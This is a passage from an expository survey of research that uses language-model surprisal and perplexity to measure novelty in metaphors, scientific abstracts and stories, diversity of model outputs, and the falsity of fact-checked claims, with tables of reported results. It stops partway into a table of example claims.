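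*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tests newer models by scoring several paraphrases of each option and keeping the best score. On a question about electric charge, rewording "charge of -3" as "negative three charge" led a model to choose the correct answer. On a Spanish question about genetics, "transmitidos por dos progenitores" (transmitted by two parents) had a log-probability of −19.2, and "De ambos progenitores" (from both parents) had −11.7. If these are natural logarithms, the second phrasing was about 1,800 times as likely. Other answers changed from correct to incorrect, so the original phrasings had raised some scores and lowered others. The paper also raises the concern that such a method could favour shorter options, because surprisal adds up over the tokens.

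### Tokens, bytes and totals

Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't remove the effect of length and can even reverse it. Every correct phrasing of the museum's date has a total surprisal of 3.3 bits. "3 May" has two tokens, so its perplexity is 3.2, while "on the third day of May" has six, so its perplexity is 1.5.

A model's perplexity also depends on its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a sentence a total surprisal of 24 bits, but one splits it into 6 tokens and the other into 12. Their perplexities are 16 and 4, although both would compress the sentence to the same length.

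Dividing surprisal by the number of bytes or characters allows a fair comparison of models on a single text, because the text's length in those units is the same for every model. It doesn't allow a fair comparison across languages. A Khmer character usually takes up three bytes and an unaccented Latin letter one, so the same surprisal per character comes to fewer bits per byte in Khmer. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) sets out the conditions each measure must meet for a fair comparison.

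| Measure | What has to be the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, or mean surprisal per token | text and tokenizer | model |
| Bits per byte or per character | text | model and tokenizer |
| Total surprisal | meaning of the text | model, tokenizer and language |

The evidence comes from 50 small models of the GPT-2 type, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. The training texts for the ten languages were translations of one another. On translated test sentences, models whose tokenizers produced more tokens had lower perplexities (rank correlation −0.93). Bits per byte correlated just as closely with the number of bytes (−0.94) and was highest for Chinese, which needs relatively few bytes. Total surprisal correlated much more weakly with the numbers of characters (−0.38), bytes (0.14) and tokens (−0.19), and none of these correlations was statistically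 significant. With only ten languages, however, a real correlation of −0.38 could easily fail to reach significance.

Total surprisal is a fair way to compare texts only when they mean the same thing, so it doesn't make a long answer comparable with a short one that has less content.

Tokens rarely match the units people care about, such as words. GPT-2 splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", while a standard scheme in linguistics splits it into "do" and "n't". Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, argue that the surprisal of the next unit is well defined only once someone has chosen the units. They want researchers to choose units that suit the question and treat the tokenizer as an implementation detail.

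They convert token probabilities to unit probabilities by adding up the probabilities of all the strings that count as the same sequence of units. For example, "Hale cited Levy" is the same three words whether there is one space before "Levy" or three. The sum over the nine phrasings of the date works the same way. A program can approximate the sum for spacing and punctuation, where there are rules for what counts as the same, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to word a fact.

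A word's surprisal can differ from the total surprisal of its tokens, because it also depends on the probability that the word ends after those tokens. Suppose a model gives the token "rain" a probability of 1/8, but half of that probability is for longer words such as "rainbow". The token then has 3 bits of surprisal, while the complete word "rain" has a probability of 1/16 and so has 4 bits.

### People and things that are new to the text

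Linguists use the term information status for a kind of newness that doesn't involve probabilities. Someone or something in a text is "given" if the text has already mentioned it and "new" if not. This is close to what earlier sections called new to the context. Steuer, Dyer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interplay of Information Status and Information Content*, explain why something new might not have high surprisal. After "I went to the hospital", the words "the doctor" introduce a new person, but mentioning the hospital has made a doctor easy to predict.

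They started from English literary texts labeled for information status and used software to copy the labels to the matching words in translations. For each of 16 languages, they then compared the surprisal of new and given words with the average surprisal of all words in that language.

Common nouns, new or given, stayed close to the average. Given pronouns were below the average in every language. Names already mentioned in the text were usually above it, so a repeated name tended to be more surprising than a common noun for something new. New names were above the average in five languages, including Basque and Turkish, and below it in Ukrainian.

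Steuer and colleagues call these results preliminary. The copied labels contained errors, especially for common nouns in Hindi and Turkish. The scoring model also used only a fixed number of preceding words, which may not always have included an earlier mention.

### Novel metaphors and rare words

Metaphors allow a different test, because people can rate how novel they are. Most English speakers no longer notice the metaphor in "to attack an argument", but "The arrested water shone and danced", from a novel by A. S. Byatt, is unusual. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) used 15,155 metaphorical words from fiction, news, academic writing and conversation. Other researchers had already collected novelty ratings for these words by showing people four metaphors at a time and asking them to pick the most novel and the most conventional.

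Surprisal correlated moderately with these ratings, at 0.42 for the best of 16 models. The correlation rose to 0.50 when the model first received the sentence with a blank in place of the metaphorical word, so that it also had the words after the blank.

The best model was the smallest version of GPT-2, and larger models in each family did worse. This is odd. If surprisal reflects novelty because novel metaphors are hard to predict, better predictors should do better. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* offers an explanation. It compares the same ratings with how rare each word is and with surprisal from the Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved at 154 points during training. The table shows results for the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen novel metaphor scores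 higher than a randomly chosen conventional one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Predictor of novelty | Rank correlation with ratings | Chance of ordering a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the word in general English | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Rarity of the word in Pythia's training data | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Surprisal, early in training | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Surprisal, after full training | 0.45 | 0.83 |

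Rarity matched the ratings better than surprisal did in every comparison, even though it requires no language model and ignores the sentence. Surprisal came closest to rarity's performance after 128 training steps, when the two had a rank correlation of 0.95. A model at that stage has learned roughly how common each word is but little about context. As training continued, surprisal depended less on rarity and agreed less with the ratings. Larger models showed the same pattern.

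One explanation is that people treat rare words as novel when they rate metaphors. Momen and colleagues tested this with two datasets that used each word in both conventional and novel metaphors, so any difference in surprisal had to come from the context rather than the word's rarity. In one dataset, which psycholinguists had written around 104 words, the smallest GPT-2 gave the novel metaphor in a pair the higher surprisal 64% of the time. Larger models generally did better, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, was correct 75% of the time. Surprisal therefore picks up some novelty that word rarity doesn't explain.

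### Longer contributions to a conversation

Length matters in a similar way when people judge how informative a whole utterance is. In *CIG*, Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026) asked people to rate, from 1 to 4, how much each utterance in 80 segments of TV debates and community discussions advanced the group's understanding of the topic. The raters first read a summary of the earlier discussion so they could recognise repetition. Chen and colleagues then compared the ratings with several quantities that a program can compute.

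| Quantity computed for each utterance | Correlation with human rating |
|---|---|
| Changes to a record of claims, counted only in relevant utterances | 0.726 |
| All changes to the record of claims | 0.720 |
| Number of separate claims | 0.713 |
| Length in tokens | 0.697 |
| Total surprisal, scored by Llama-3.2-3B | 0.678 |
| Number of named people, places and organisations | 0.466 |

Total surprisal looks like a good predictor until you compare it with length. It is the mean surprisal multiplied by the number of tokens, so it rises with length even if every token is ordinary, and counting the tokens did slightly better. (With ratings from GPT-5 in place of the human ones, surprisal was just ahead, at 0.691 against 0.687.)

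To build the record of claims, a language model breaks each utterance into single statements and compares them with what the same speaker has said before. It records a statement as a change if it is new, corrects an earlier statement or makes one more specific, but not if the speaker has already said it. The record comes closer to measuring new information than surprisal does, but it outperforms length only slightly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may have had an advantage because the summaries that the raters read came from the same record. It also isn't a pure measure of novelty, because one speaker repeating another's point counts as a change. The software keeps each speaker's claims separate to preserve disagreements.

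### Frequency as part of the information

There is a reasonable objection to treating word frequency as a confound. In Shannon's sense, a rare word really does carry more information than a common one. The formula for pointwise mutual information can be rearranged to show this:

surprisal of a word in context = surprisal of the word alone − bits saved by the context

A word's surprisal without context is its rarity on a logarithmic scale. Frequency is therefore a component of surprisal, and removing it would produce a different measure.

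Whether that component counts as new information depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose "doctor" makes up one word in 10,000 and "physician" one in 100,000, and that the context of a sentence about a hospital lowers the surprisal of either word by 10 bits. "Doctor" then has a surprisal of 3.3 bits and "physician" 6.6. The extra 3.3 bits may reflect the writer's style, but they add no information about the hospital. Replacing words with synonyms and scoring the text again can show how much of a score comes from word choice.

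"Dachshund" is also rarer than "dog", but its extra bits do describe the animal. A correction for frequency would remove them along with the extra bits for "physician", because it doesn't take the meaning of either word into account.

Kiegeland and colleagues tested whether surprisal adds anything to what word length and frequency already predict about reading time. They used eye movements from 46 people who read 12 short Wikipedia passages. They first predicted how long people looked at each word from its length and frequency and those of the word before it. Adding surprisal from GPT-2 improved the predictions of total reading time for tokens and words, but not for single characters, which readers rarely look at individually. So context contributes something that frequency doesn't, at least to reading effort.

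### Comparing an utterance with its alternatives

A kind of answer can be likely even when every example of it is unlikely. If a story introduces Mary as a surprising person and then has her digging a hole, readers tend to find the sentence easier if she digs with a fork than with a shovel. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, found no such reversal in surprisal in any of the nine models they tested. Describing Mary as surprising rather than boring lowered the surprisal of "fork", but "shovel" still had the lower surprisal.

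Their explanation is that there are so many odd tools to dig with that no single one becomes more likely than a shovel. If the story raises the probability of an odd tool to 0.6, and there are thirty equally likely ones, each has 5.6 bits of surprisal, while a shovel with a probability of 0.3 has only 1.7. When Liu and colleagues had the models complete the sentences instead, the completions became more varied and less typical, as one would expect if the models were giving more probability to odd tools as a group.

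*Information Value* (Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández, 2023) defines an utterance's information value as its distance from a set of plausible alternatives. A language model reads the context and writes up to 100 continuations. A program then measures how far the actual utterance is from each of them in words, grammatical structure or meaning, and takes either the average or the smallest distance. To compare meanings, it turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. "3 May" and "May 3rd" should then be close together however the model divides its probability between them.

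Giulianelli and colleagues compared information value with surprisal as predictors of how people respond to text. The table gives the absolute correlation for the best version of each measure.

| What people did | Information value | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Rated how plausible a turn was in a phone conversation | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Rated how plausible a turn was in a written dialogue | 0.58 | 0.46 |
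| Rated how acceptable a Wikipedia sentence was | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Read sentences while a device tracked their eyes | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Read sentences one word at a time | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Information value did better than surprisal on the dialogues, where comparing meanings worked best. But nine in ten of the rated turns were random turns from other conversations, so much of the task was to recognise replies that didn't belong. A measure that is good at this would give a high score to a recipe in reply to the museum question. Surprisal did much better than information value on Wikipedia sentences degraded by machine translation into another language and back.

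Comparing meanings can also miss factual differences. "The east wing reopened on 3 May" and "The east wing reopened on 4 May" can't both be true, but their embeddings are probably very close. Chen and colleagues' software keeps a record of claims. If a speaker gave one date and later the other, it should detect a contradiction and replace the old claim with the new one, even if the new date was wrong.

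## Perplexity as a novelty score for research papers and creative writing

Editors, funders and prize juries look for work that is new to the world, and they receive far more than they have time to read. A score computed in seconds would help them if it tracked new ideas. Several researchers have tested whether perplexity does this by comparing it with experts' and readers' opinions of real papers and stories. Most of these tests score the text alone, without a prompt, and treat the scoring model's training data as a stand-in for what people already know.

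### A first attempt with GPT-2

*A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications* (Wang, 2024) treats new research as an unusual combination of familiar things and uses average surprisal to measure how unusual the combination is. Wang trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on English Wikipedia to serve as a rough model of established knowledge.

The first trial used a passage about quantum physics that ends by proposing a method that works "at" some temperature. The model's top prediction for the next word was "low", with a probability of 0.17, or a surprisal of 2.6 bits. "Room" ranked sixth, at 0.05, or 4.4 bits. Physicists usually observe quantum entanglement at low temperatures because heat disturbs it, so a room-temperature method would be more novel. But the surprisal of "room" is 4.4 bits whether or not the method works.

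Wang then studied 83 short papers from a yearly competition in authorship verification, the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. Three experts judged which papers had novel methods or findings. Of the 80 papers long enough to score, all three judged 25 to be novel. These had higher average surprisal than the rest (p = 0.005), a difference that works out to roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

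Eight papers scored above 5 bits per token even though the experts had not agreed that they were novel. Two were full of mathematical formulas, and one addressed the reader informally as "you". Three came from a single team that had its own consistent style and reported small improvements to one method. The last two scored only slightly above 5 bits. So in six of the eight, the extra surprise seems to have come from the writing.

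### Two million abstracts

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, by Zhen Zhang and James Evans, applies the same idea on a far larger scale. They computed the perplexity of more than two million abstracts with five open models (OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and GPT-2). Each model scored only papers that appeared after its training data ended. One abstract, about how liquids turn into glass, proposes a "distortions-sensitive" analysis. Llama-3-8B gave the token "distort" a probability of about two in a million, a surprisal of 19 bits.

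The four newer models ranked the papers in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. To check whether the ranking was related to scientific surprise, Zhang and Evans collected 33 papers from three year-end lists of notable science in 2024, including *Nature*'s and *Physics World*'s. They also asked 11 scientists from different fields to nominate papers that had surprised them and papers that hadn't. The table gives average perplexity under two of the models.

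| Papers | Number | OLMo-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All natural and social science papers | about 1.8 million | 13.6 | 9.2 |
| On a year-end list | 33 | 18.7 | 11.8 |
| Nominated as surprising | 33 | 21.8 | 13.2 |
| Nominated as unsurprising | 20 | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| Retracted by the journal | 354 | 15.6 | 12.0 |

The papers on the year-end lists had perplexities 0.44 to 0.68 standard deviations above the average, depending on the model. Under Llama-3-8B, the gap is about a third of a bit per token. The surprising nominations were 0.92 to 1.31 standard deviations higher than the unsurprising ones, a large difference, though it is based on 53 papers. The unsurprising nominations had about the same perplexity as papers in general.

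The retracted papers also scored above average. Under Llama-3-8B they scored slightly higher than the papers on the year-end lists, and under the other three models they scored between the average and those papers. High-scoring papers are therefore more likely than other papers to be either celebrated or retracted.

### Reviewers, journals and funders

Zhang and Evans expected surprising papers to divide opinion, so they looked at what happened to high-perplexity papers during and after review. With this many papers, a very small difference can be highly statistically significant, so the effect sizes are more informative than the p-values.

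Many of the effect sizes are odds ratios for the logarithm of perplexity. If the logarithm is natural, an odds ratio of 2 means the odds of an outcome double when perplexity rises by a factor of about 2.7. Under Llama-3-8B, that rise would take a paper from the average perplexity of 9.2 to about 25, almost three standard deviations higher.

The first six rows of the table cover two separate sets of AI conference papers, one of 8,005 papers with review scores and one of 10,766 papers for the awards. The last two rows cover the journal articles.

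| Outcome | Association with higher perplexity | Models for which it was not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from reviewers | correlation 0.03 to 0.07 | none |
| Gap between a paper's highest and lowest rating | wider by 0.03 to 0.10 standard deviations | Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B |
| Reviewers' confidence in their ratings | correlation −0.002 to −0.05 | Llama-3-8B |
| Rating in the top 5% | odds ratio 1.69 to 2.10 | none |
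| Rating in the bottom 5% | odds ratio 0.56 to 0.99 | Llama-3-8B |
| Best-paper or similar award | winners 0.20 to 0.28 standard deviations higher | none |
| Journal in the top 5% by impact factor | odds ratio 1.72 to 1.96 | none |
| Journal in the bottom 5% by impact factor | odds ratio 1.65 to 2.05 | none |

(A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its recent articles receive.)

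A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in ratings, and a correlation of 0.03 for about a tenth of one percent, which is too little to predict what reviewers will think of a particular paper. The award result is clearer, because it held for all four models and remained after adjusting for the conference and the length of the abstract. But the difference was small. Under Llama-3-8B, the 127 winners had an average perplexity of 13.6 and the other papers 12.8, a difference of less than a tenth of a bit per token.

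The evidence that perplexing papers divide reviewers is weak. With OLMo-7B, where the effect was largest, a paper's highest and lowest ratings were 2.23 points apart on average in the most perplexing fifth of papers and 2.10 in the least perplexing fifth. A separate test of whether ratings spread out as perplexity rises was significant for OLMo-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for OLMo-1B or DeepSeek-LLM-7B, and a regression pooling all four models found no significant trend. The reviewers' language is better evidence. In reviews of the most perplexing fifth, Zhang and Evans counted 15% to 28% more words such as "perhaps" and "might".

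The researchers also used GPT-2 to score 297,101 papers with known submission and acceptance dates. The paper's abstract mentions longer editorial delays, and the odds of being among the slowest 1% rose with perplexity (odds ratio 1.23), but the odds of being among the fastest 1% rose more (1.92). Very quick acceptance is hard to explain if high perplexity marks ideas that editors find hard to believe. Journals and fields also differ in how long acceptance normally takes, and the checks on this result cover abstract length and the definition of "extreme", but not field.

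Zhang and Evans describe journal outcomes as bimodal, with perplexing papers appearing disproportionately in the best and worst journals. After they adjusted for field, abstract length and publication date, the odds ratio for a top journal was still 1.84 to 2.03. For a bottom journal it fell to between 1.12 and 1.37, so much of the association with bottom journals seems to reflect the mix of fields. The association with top journals also varies by field. The odds ratio was 4.5 in agricultural science but just below 1 in engineering and mathematics, where perplexing papers were slightly less likely to appear in top journals.

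In the natural and social sciences, citations rose with perplexity at first and then fell sharply, and within the top 5% of journals the correlation was about −0.12. The paper interprets this as a sign that surprising work takes longer to win acceptance. That may be right, but the articles date from 2023 onwards, which is too recent to show whether the citations arrive later.

The link between perplexity and funding varied widely by funder. High-perplexity papers were much more likely to acknowledge money from DARPA, the US defence research agency known for risky projects, with an odds ratio of 2.2 to 3.6. They were less likely to acknowledge money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), with an odds ratio of 0.46 to 0.57. Zhang and Evans see this as evidence that defence agencies are good at spotting work that could change a field. But they report no adjustment for field in this comparison,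 and the NIH mostly funds medical research, where abstracts tend to follow a fixed pattern of background, methods, results and conclusions. A model could easily predict that pattern even if the findings were startling.

### Surprising ideas or unusual wording

Rare words raise perplexity whatever idea they express, so Zhang and Evans needed to show that their scores reflect more than vocabulary. They took 1,000 abstracts, replaced between one and ten nouns, verbs or adjectives in each with synonyms, and rescored them. The average score change stayed under half a standard deviation and levelled off as they replaced more words. They conclude that perplexity captures scientific meaning and not just phrasing.

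This is weaker than it sounds, because a change within the limit of half a standard deviation could still be as large as the gap between the year-end lists and other papers, which was 0.44 standard deviations with DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Swapping ten words also changes only a small part of an abstract, and it keeps the sentence structure, technical terms and general style that caused Wang's false alarms.

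The second piece of evidence is that titles containing "create", "paradigm" or "unconventional" were more common among papers with above-median perplexity, while titles containing "follow", "compare" or "confirm" were more common among the rest. This is consistent with perplexing papers being more novel, but also with their authors being more inclined to claim novelty. The lists for titles and abstracts don't always agree. "Find" was more common in the titles of perplexing papers but in the abstracts of predictable ones, and "typical" was the other way round. A further test confirmed that the listed words were unevenly distributed between the two groups, but Zhang and Evans had chosen them because they were unevenly distributed.

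A more worrying sign is that the smallest model tested, OLMo-1B, did best, although the paper argues that perplexity should become a better measure of scientific surprise as language models improve. OLMo-1B separated the surprising nominations from the unsurprising ones by 1.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 for Llama-3-8B. Most of the reviewer results also failed for Llama-3-8B. Ratings of metaphors showed the same pattern, probably because the surprisal of weaker models depends more on how rare a word is. If that is also happening here, rare vocabulary is part of what predicts the scientists' nominations.

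Combining fields may also raise a paper's perplexity. When perplexity rose by a factor of 2.7, the ratio of references outside a paper's own fields to references inside them rose by 33% to 62%, and citations from other fields rose by 18% to 31%. Some of this may be real novelty, since applying one field's methods to another's problem is a classic way to find something new. But a routine study that needs the terms of both marine biology and contract law would also be hard to predict, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

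Abstracts are free of the formulas that inflated the scores of some of Wang's papers, and they state the main claim, but much of a paper's novelty may lie elsewhere. An author can announce a new experimental technique or dataset in very ordinary sentences, and Zhang and Evans acknowledge that it might not make the abstract perplexing, even if it changes a field.

### The opposite result in the humanities

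In the arts and humanities, the relationship with prestige ran the other way. Among 74,881 papers, the odds ratio for a top-5% journal was 0.23 to 0.32, and for a bottom-5% journal 3.6 to 5.2. The correlation between perplexity and impact factor was −0.23 to −0.30, several times stronger than any of the correlations with reviewers' ratings of AI papers. Perplexing papers also had fewer citations and, in their reference lists, fewer links to other fields. (For citations from other fields, the decline was not significant with Llama-3-8B or DeepSeek-LLM-7B.)

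Adjusting for field, abstract length and date brings the odds ratios much closer to 1, at 0.73 to 0.78 for top journals and 1.47 to 1.73 for bottom ones, but doesn't change their direction. The confidence intervals also become narrower, which is unusual after adding controls. This suggests that the two analyses may use different scales, so the true size of the change is uncertain.

Zhang and Evans infer that science rewards surprise and humanistic scholarship does not. A simpler possibility is that the humanities journals with high impact factors are just those closest to the social sciences, with abstracts in a more standard form. Humanities scholars publish much of their most important work as books, and impact factors are a poor guide to prestige in many of their fields. Either way, the same perplexity score would count in favour of a physics paper and against a philosophy paper.

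### Stories and phrases

Creative writing has no list of breakthroughs, so researchers have to ask readers. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people on a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without knowing who wrote them, 115 volunteers rated stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, including novelty, surprise and overall creativity. The scoring model was the base version of Llama-3-8B.

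Perplexity had a weak negative correlation with almost every quality. The strongest correlations were −0.23 with effectiveness and −0.21 with elaboration, so readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories. Tutone and colleagues suggest that very unpredictable text may seem disjointed. When they analyzed human and AI stories separately, the negative correlations appeared in the human stories but were negligible in the AI stories.

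The ratings are noisy, with only 2.2 per story on average, and most of the raters were native Italian speakers who could choose to read an Italian version. Such noise pulls correlations towards zero, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger, but it is unlikely to be strongly positive. The other automatic measures did little better. For example, the Creativity Index, which searches a huge collection of web text for a story's phrases, had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity.

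Tutone and colleagues also had Llama-3.3-70B rate the stories, and compared its ratings with the stories' perplexity under the same model. The correlation was negative for all eleven qualities, and moderately so for novelty and originality. If the ratings had reflected how hard the model found each story to predict, stories with high perplexity should have received high marks for surprise. The negative correlations may partly be due to the model's strong preference for AI stories, all of which it gave full marks for originality and creativity.

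Perplexity does better with short phrases. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), annotators marked the creative expressions in a text, and the odds that they marked an expression rose 1.96 times with each standard deviation increase in log perplexity. Only 8% of the 605 creative expressions were in the lowest quarter for perplexity, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity, and the vast majority of highly novel expressions were not judged creative. So perplexity can narrow a search for creative phrases, but most of the phrases it finds won't be creative.

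The difference between phrases and stories makes sense. A striking image may take up five tokens in a story of 500, so it barely changes the story's average surprise per token. That average depends mostly on the rest of the prose, including awkward sentences and mistakes.

Other comparisons are inconsistent. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) finds that perplexity tended to be higher for AI-written plots than for human ones, and higher for conventional solutions to problems than for unconventional ones, which is the reverse of what a novelty score should show. But the introductions of rejected research papers had lower perplexity than those of accepted papers, which agrees with Zhang and Evans's results on ratings and awards. The 2025 paper concludes that perplexity measures fluency more than new ideas.

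*Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) tests whether a model's performance on unusual material predicts its place in LM Arena's creative-writing ranking. Sorting the material by the rarity of its word sequences worked fairly well, with higher agreement with the ranking in the more novel half. Using a base model's perplexity instead gave a relationship that was close to zero and inconsistent in direction.

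### Surprise at the tenth answer

Instead of asking whether one text is new, a researcher can ask whether a set of texts differ from one another. *I've Seen How This Goes*, by Matthew Khoriaty, David Williams-King and Shi Feng, uses surprisal to measure this diversity. If ten stories all have the same plot, a model that has read nine of them should find the tenth easy to predict. The calculation has five steps:

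1. Collect n responses to the same prompt, for example ten.
2. Give a scoring model the prompt and all the responses in a row, and measure the surprisal of the last one in bits per byte.
3. Repeat this with the responses in many random orders and take the average, called aₙ.
4. Score each response again after the prompt alone, average the results to get h bits per byte, and calculate the coherence C = 2^(−h).
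5. Multiply the two: score = C × aₙ.

The coherence term C is the inverse of the average perplexity per byte, so it is close to zero for random characters and keeps them from scoring high. The score rises with the surprise that remains after the model has seen the other responses, but falls with the surprise of each response by itself.

Khoriaty and colleagues tried the measure on five kinds of artificial response sets. The first four columns of numbers below come from using Qwen2.5-3B as the scoring model, and the last column shows the score with GPT-2.

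| Ten responses | Bits per byte after the prompt | Bits per byte after the other nine | Coherence | Score | Score with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 7.18 | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Paraphrases of one text | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Several kinds of text (recipe, poem, code) | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Several kinds of text with the words scrambled | 2.36 | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
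| A mixture of coherent and incoherent text | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The mixture came first with both models, although the coherent set with several kinds of text was supposed to. The coherent set did beat the paraphrases and the noise with both models, but Qwen2.5-3B ranked the scrambled texts above it. Khoriaty and colleagues explain that ten responses contain several examples of each kind, so a capable model learns the patterns and aₙ drops. They recommend looking at how surprisal falls from the first response to the tenth, as well as at the final score. They had also hoped that one incoherent response would drag down the score for a whole set, but the mixture's coherence was still 0.46.

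The formula itself also gives higher scores to slightly garbled text. Suppose the responses have nothing in common, so reading the others doesn't help with prediction and aₙ equals h. The score is then h × 2^(−h), which is largest when h is about 1.44 bits per byte. Fluent text at 0.8 bits per byte scores 0.46, text at 1.44 scores 0.53, and text at 2.4, which is about as unpredictable as the scrambled sets, scores 0.45. Real noise scores close to zero, but moderate disorder leaves the score about the same or raises it.

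The surprisal term works better when every response is coherent. In another experiment, Khoriaty and colleagues drew 20 short pieces about rain from between one and ten formats, such as haiku, recipe and legal disclaimer. The surprisal of the last piece rose steadily, from 9 bits with one format to 78 bits with ten. They also found that a response in one format could make a response in another easier to predict but not the other way round, whereas real mutual information is the same in both directions. Some formats made others harder to predict, as when a haiku followed a scientific fact, because scientific facts seldom have lines of three words.

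For a comparison with human writing, they used McDiv, a set of benchmark tasks with 6,002 groups of five responses by crowd workers. To make a varied group, a worker wrote five different continuations of a text. To make a uniform one, the same worker picked one of the five and paraphrased it five times. They tested how often a single cut-off on the score could tell the two kinds of group apart. In the task where the score did best, it was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 89.7% for a score that compares sentence embeddings. In the other two tasks it was right 72.4% and 71.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% and 86.7%. Using a larger scoring model did not close the gap.

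These figures may overstate how well the measure works, since Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing its results on this benchmark. But the benchmark also puts the measure at a disadvantage, because the workers tended to paraphrase their more dramatic endings, so the uniform groups were often more surprising to begin with. On a harder subset, built so that counting distinct phrases would be useless (that method scored 51% in one task, which is chance), the measure still scored 78.5%.

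Diversity in this sense is only novelty relative to the other responses. Ten different stock plots would score well, though a reader would have seen all of them before.

The most useful application so far is tracking how a model changes during development. OLMo-2-7B is an open model with released versions from four stages of training: the base model, trained on raw text; a version trained on example answers; one trained on people's or models' preferences between answers; and a final version rewarded for answers that a program can check. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from each version and scored them with Qwen2.5-3B.

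| Stage | 150 general instructions | 39 prompts from a test of varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After training on example answers | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After training on preferences | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Final version | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Most of the decline came at the first step, and the last step changed very little. Because surprisal per byte falls as a response gets longer, they cut all the responses to a prompt to the same length and dropped 111 of the 300 prompts because that length was too short. The decline also appeared without the cutting, and in measures based on word counts and embeddings. They ran this experiment after settling on the formula, so it is better evidence than the benchmark.

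The base model scored 0.48, close to the 0.46 that fluent responses with nothing in common would get, so seeing some of its answers to a prompt barely helped the scoring model predict the others. Some of that variety may be rambling, which the formula doesn't screen out. The drop to 0.28 after post-training could mean that reading nine answers made the tenth considerably easier to predict, that the answers were more predictable from the start, or both. The score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

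## High perplexity as a sign of falsehood

A surprising statement may be wrong rather than new. Zhang and Evans found above-average perplexity in retracted papers as well as in celebrated ones. Since 2020, several teams have tested whether high perplexity can identify false claims, mostly using short statements that had already been fact-checked.

### Why false claims should be less probable

Most people who write about the capital of Malta name Valletta, so a model trained on their text gives "Valletta" a high probability. Mistakes are rarer and differ from one another, so no single wrong city gets much probability. A false claim should therefore contain at least one token with high surprisal. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "5G communication transmits". After this phrase, a model that has learned from reliable text gives "information"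 a probability of 0.7 (a surprisal of 0.5 bits) and "COVID-19" a probability of 0.0002 (12.3 bits).

Training data can't cover later events, so the argument's second step is to give the model reliable evidence before it scores the claim. A true claim will tend to repeat information in the evidence, so the evidence should reduce the surprisal of a true claim by more bits than that of a false one.

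Both steps assume that the model's training data or context is mostly right about the claim. The first step fails for a popular myth, because repetition makes the myth easy to predict.

### The first tests, on claims about COVID-19

Lee and colleagues' scoring model, GPT-2, couldn't have learned about the subject of their claims, because it dates from 2019 and they collected the claims in the first months of the pandemic. One set had 142 scientific claims, 101 of them false, from health authorities and a medical news site. The other had 340 mostly political claims, 263 of them false, from the fact-checking site Politifact.

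For each claim, a program looked for the three most relevant sentences. It searched 59,000 scholarly articles for the scientific claims and the journalists' source material for the political ones, leaving out the journalists' verdicts and any sentence identical to the claim. Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further on all the evidence, measured the perplexity of each claim, and called a claim false if its perplexity was above a cut-off. They set the cut-off, which was between 15 and 24, using claims known to be true or false.

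Some true and false claims had very different perplexities, such as 3.4 for "COVID-19 spreads from person to person" and 178.2 for "5G helps COVID-19 spread". Overall, the method was right about 75.4% of the scientific claims and 74.4% of the political ones, but calling every claim false would have been right 71.1% and 77.4% of the time. The method's accuracy figures may also be slightly too high, because Lee and colleagues tried several lengths of training on the evidence and reported the one with the best results.

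The method's advantage was that it needed very little labelled data. A classifier trained on about 10,000 older Politifact claims, with details about each speaker, did better on the political claims (80.3%) but was right about only 42.3% of the scientific ones.

The method mistakenly gave an extremely high score to one true claim, about a company with links to the Kushner family, because the sentence was oddly constructed, ending in "Imagine that, profits over national safety". It also made mistakes when the evidence merely negated a false claim. For the claim that ibuprofen makes COVID-19 worse, the best evidence was a sentence stating that no current evidence showed this. That sentence contained nearly all the words of the claim, which made the claim easier to predict.

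### Evidence in the prompt

A year later, in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) put the evidence in front of the claim instead of training the model on it. They scored each claim by its conditional perplexity given the evidence, and set the cut-off from 2, 10 or 50 labelled examples without changing the model.

To introduce the idea, they scored six claims with the smallest GPT-2 and no evidence at all.

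| Claim | Supported? | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
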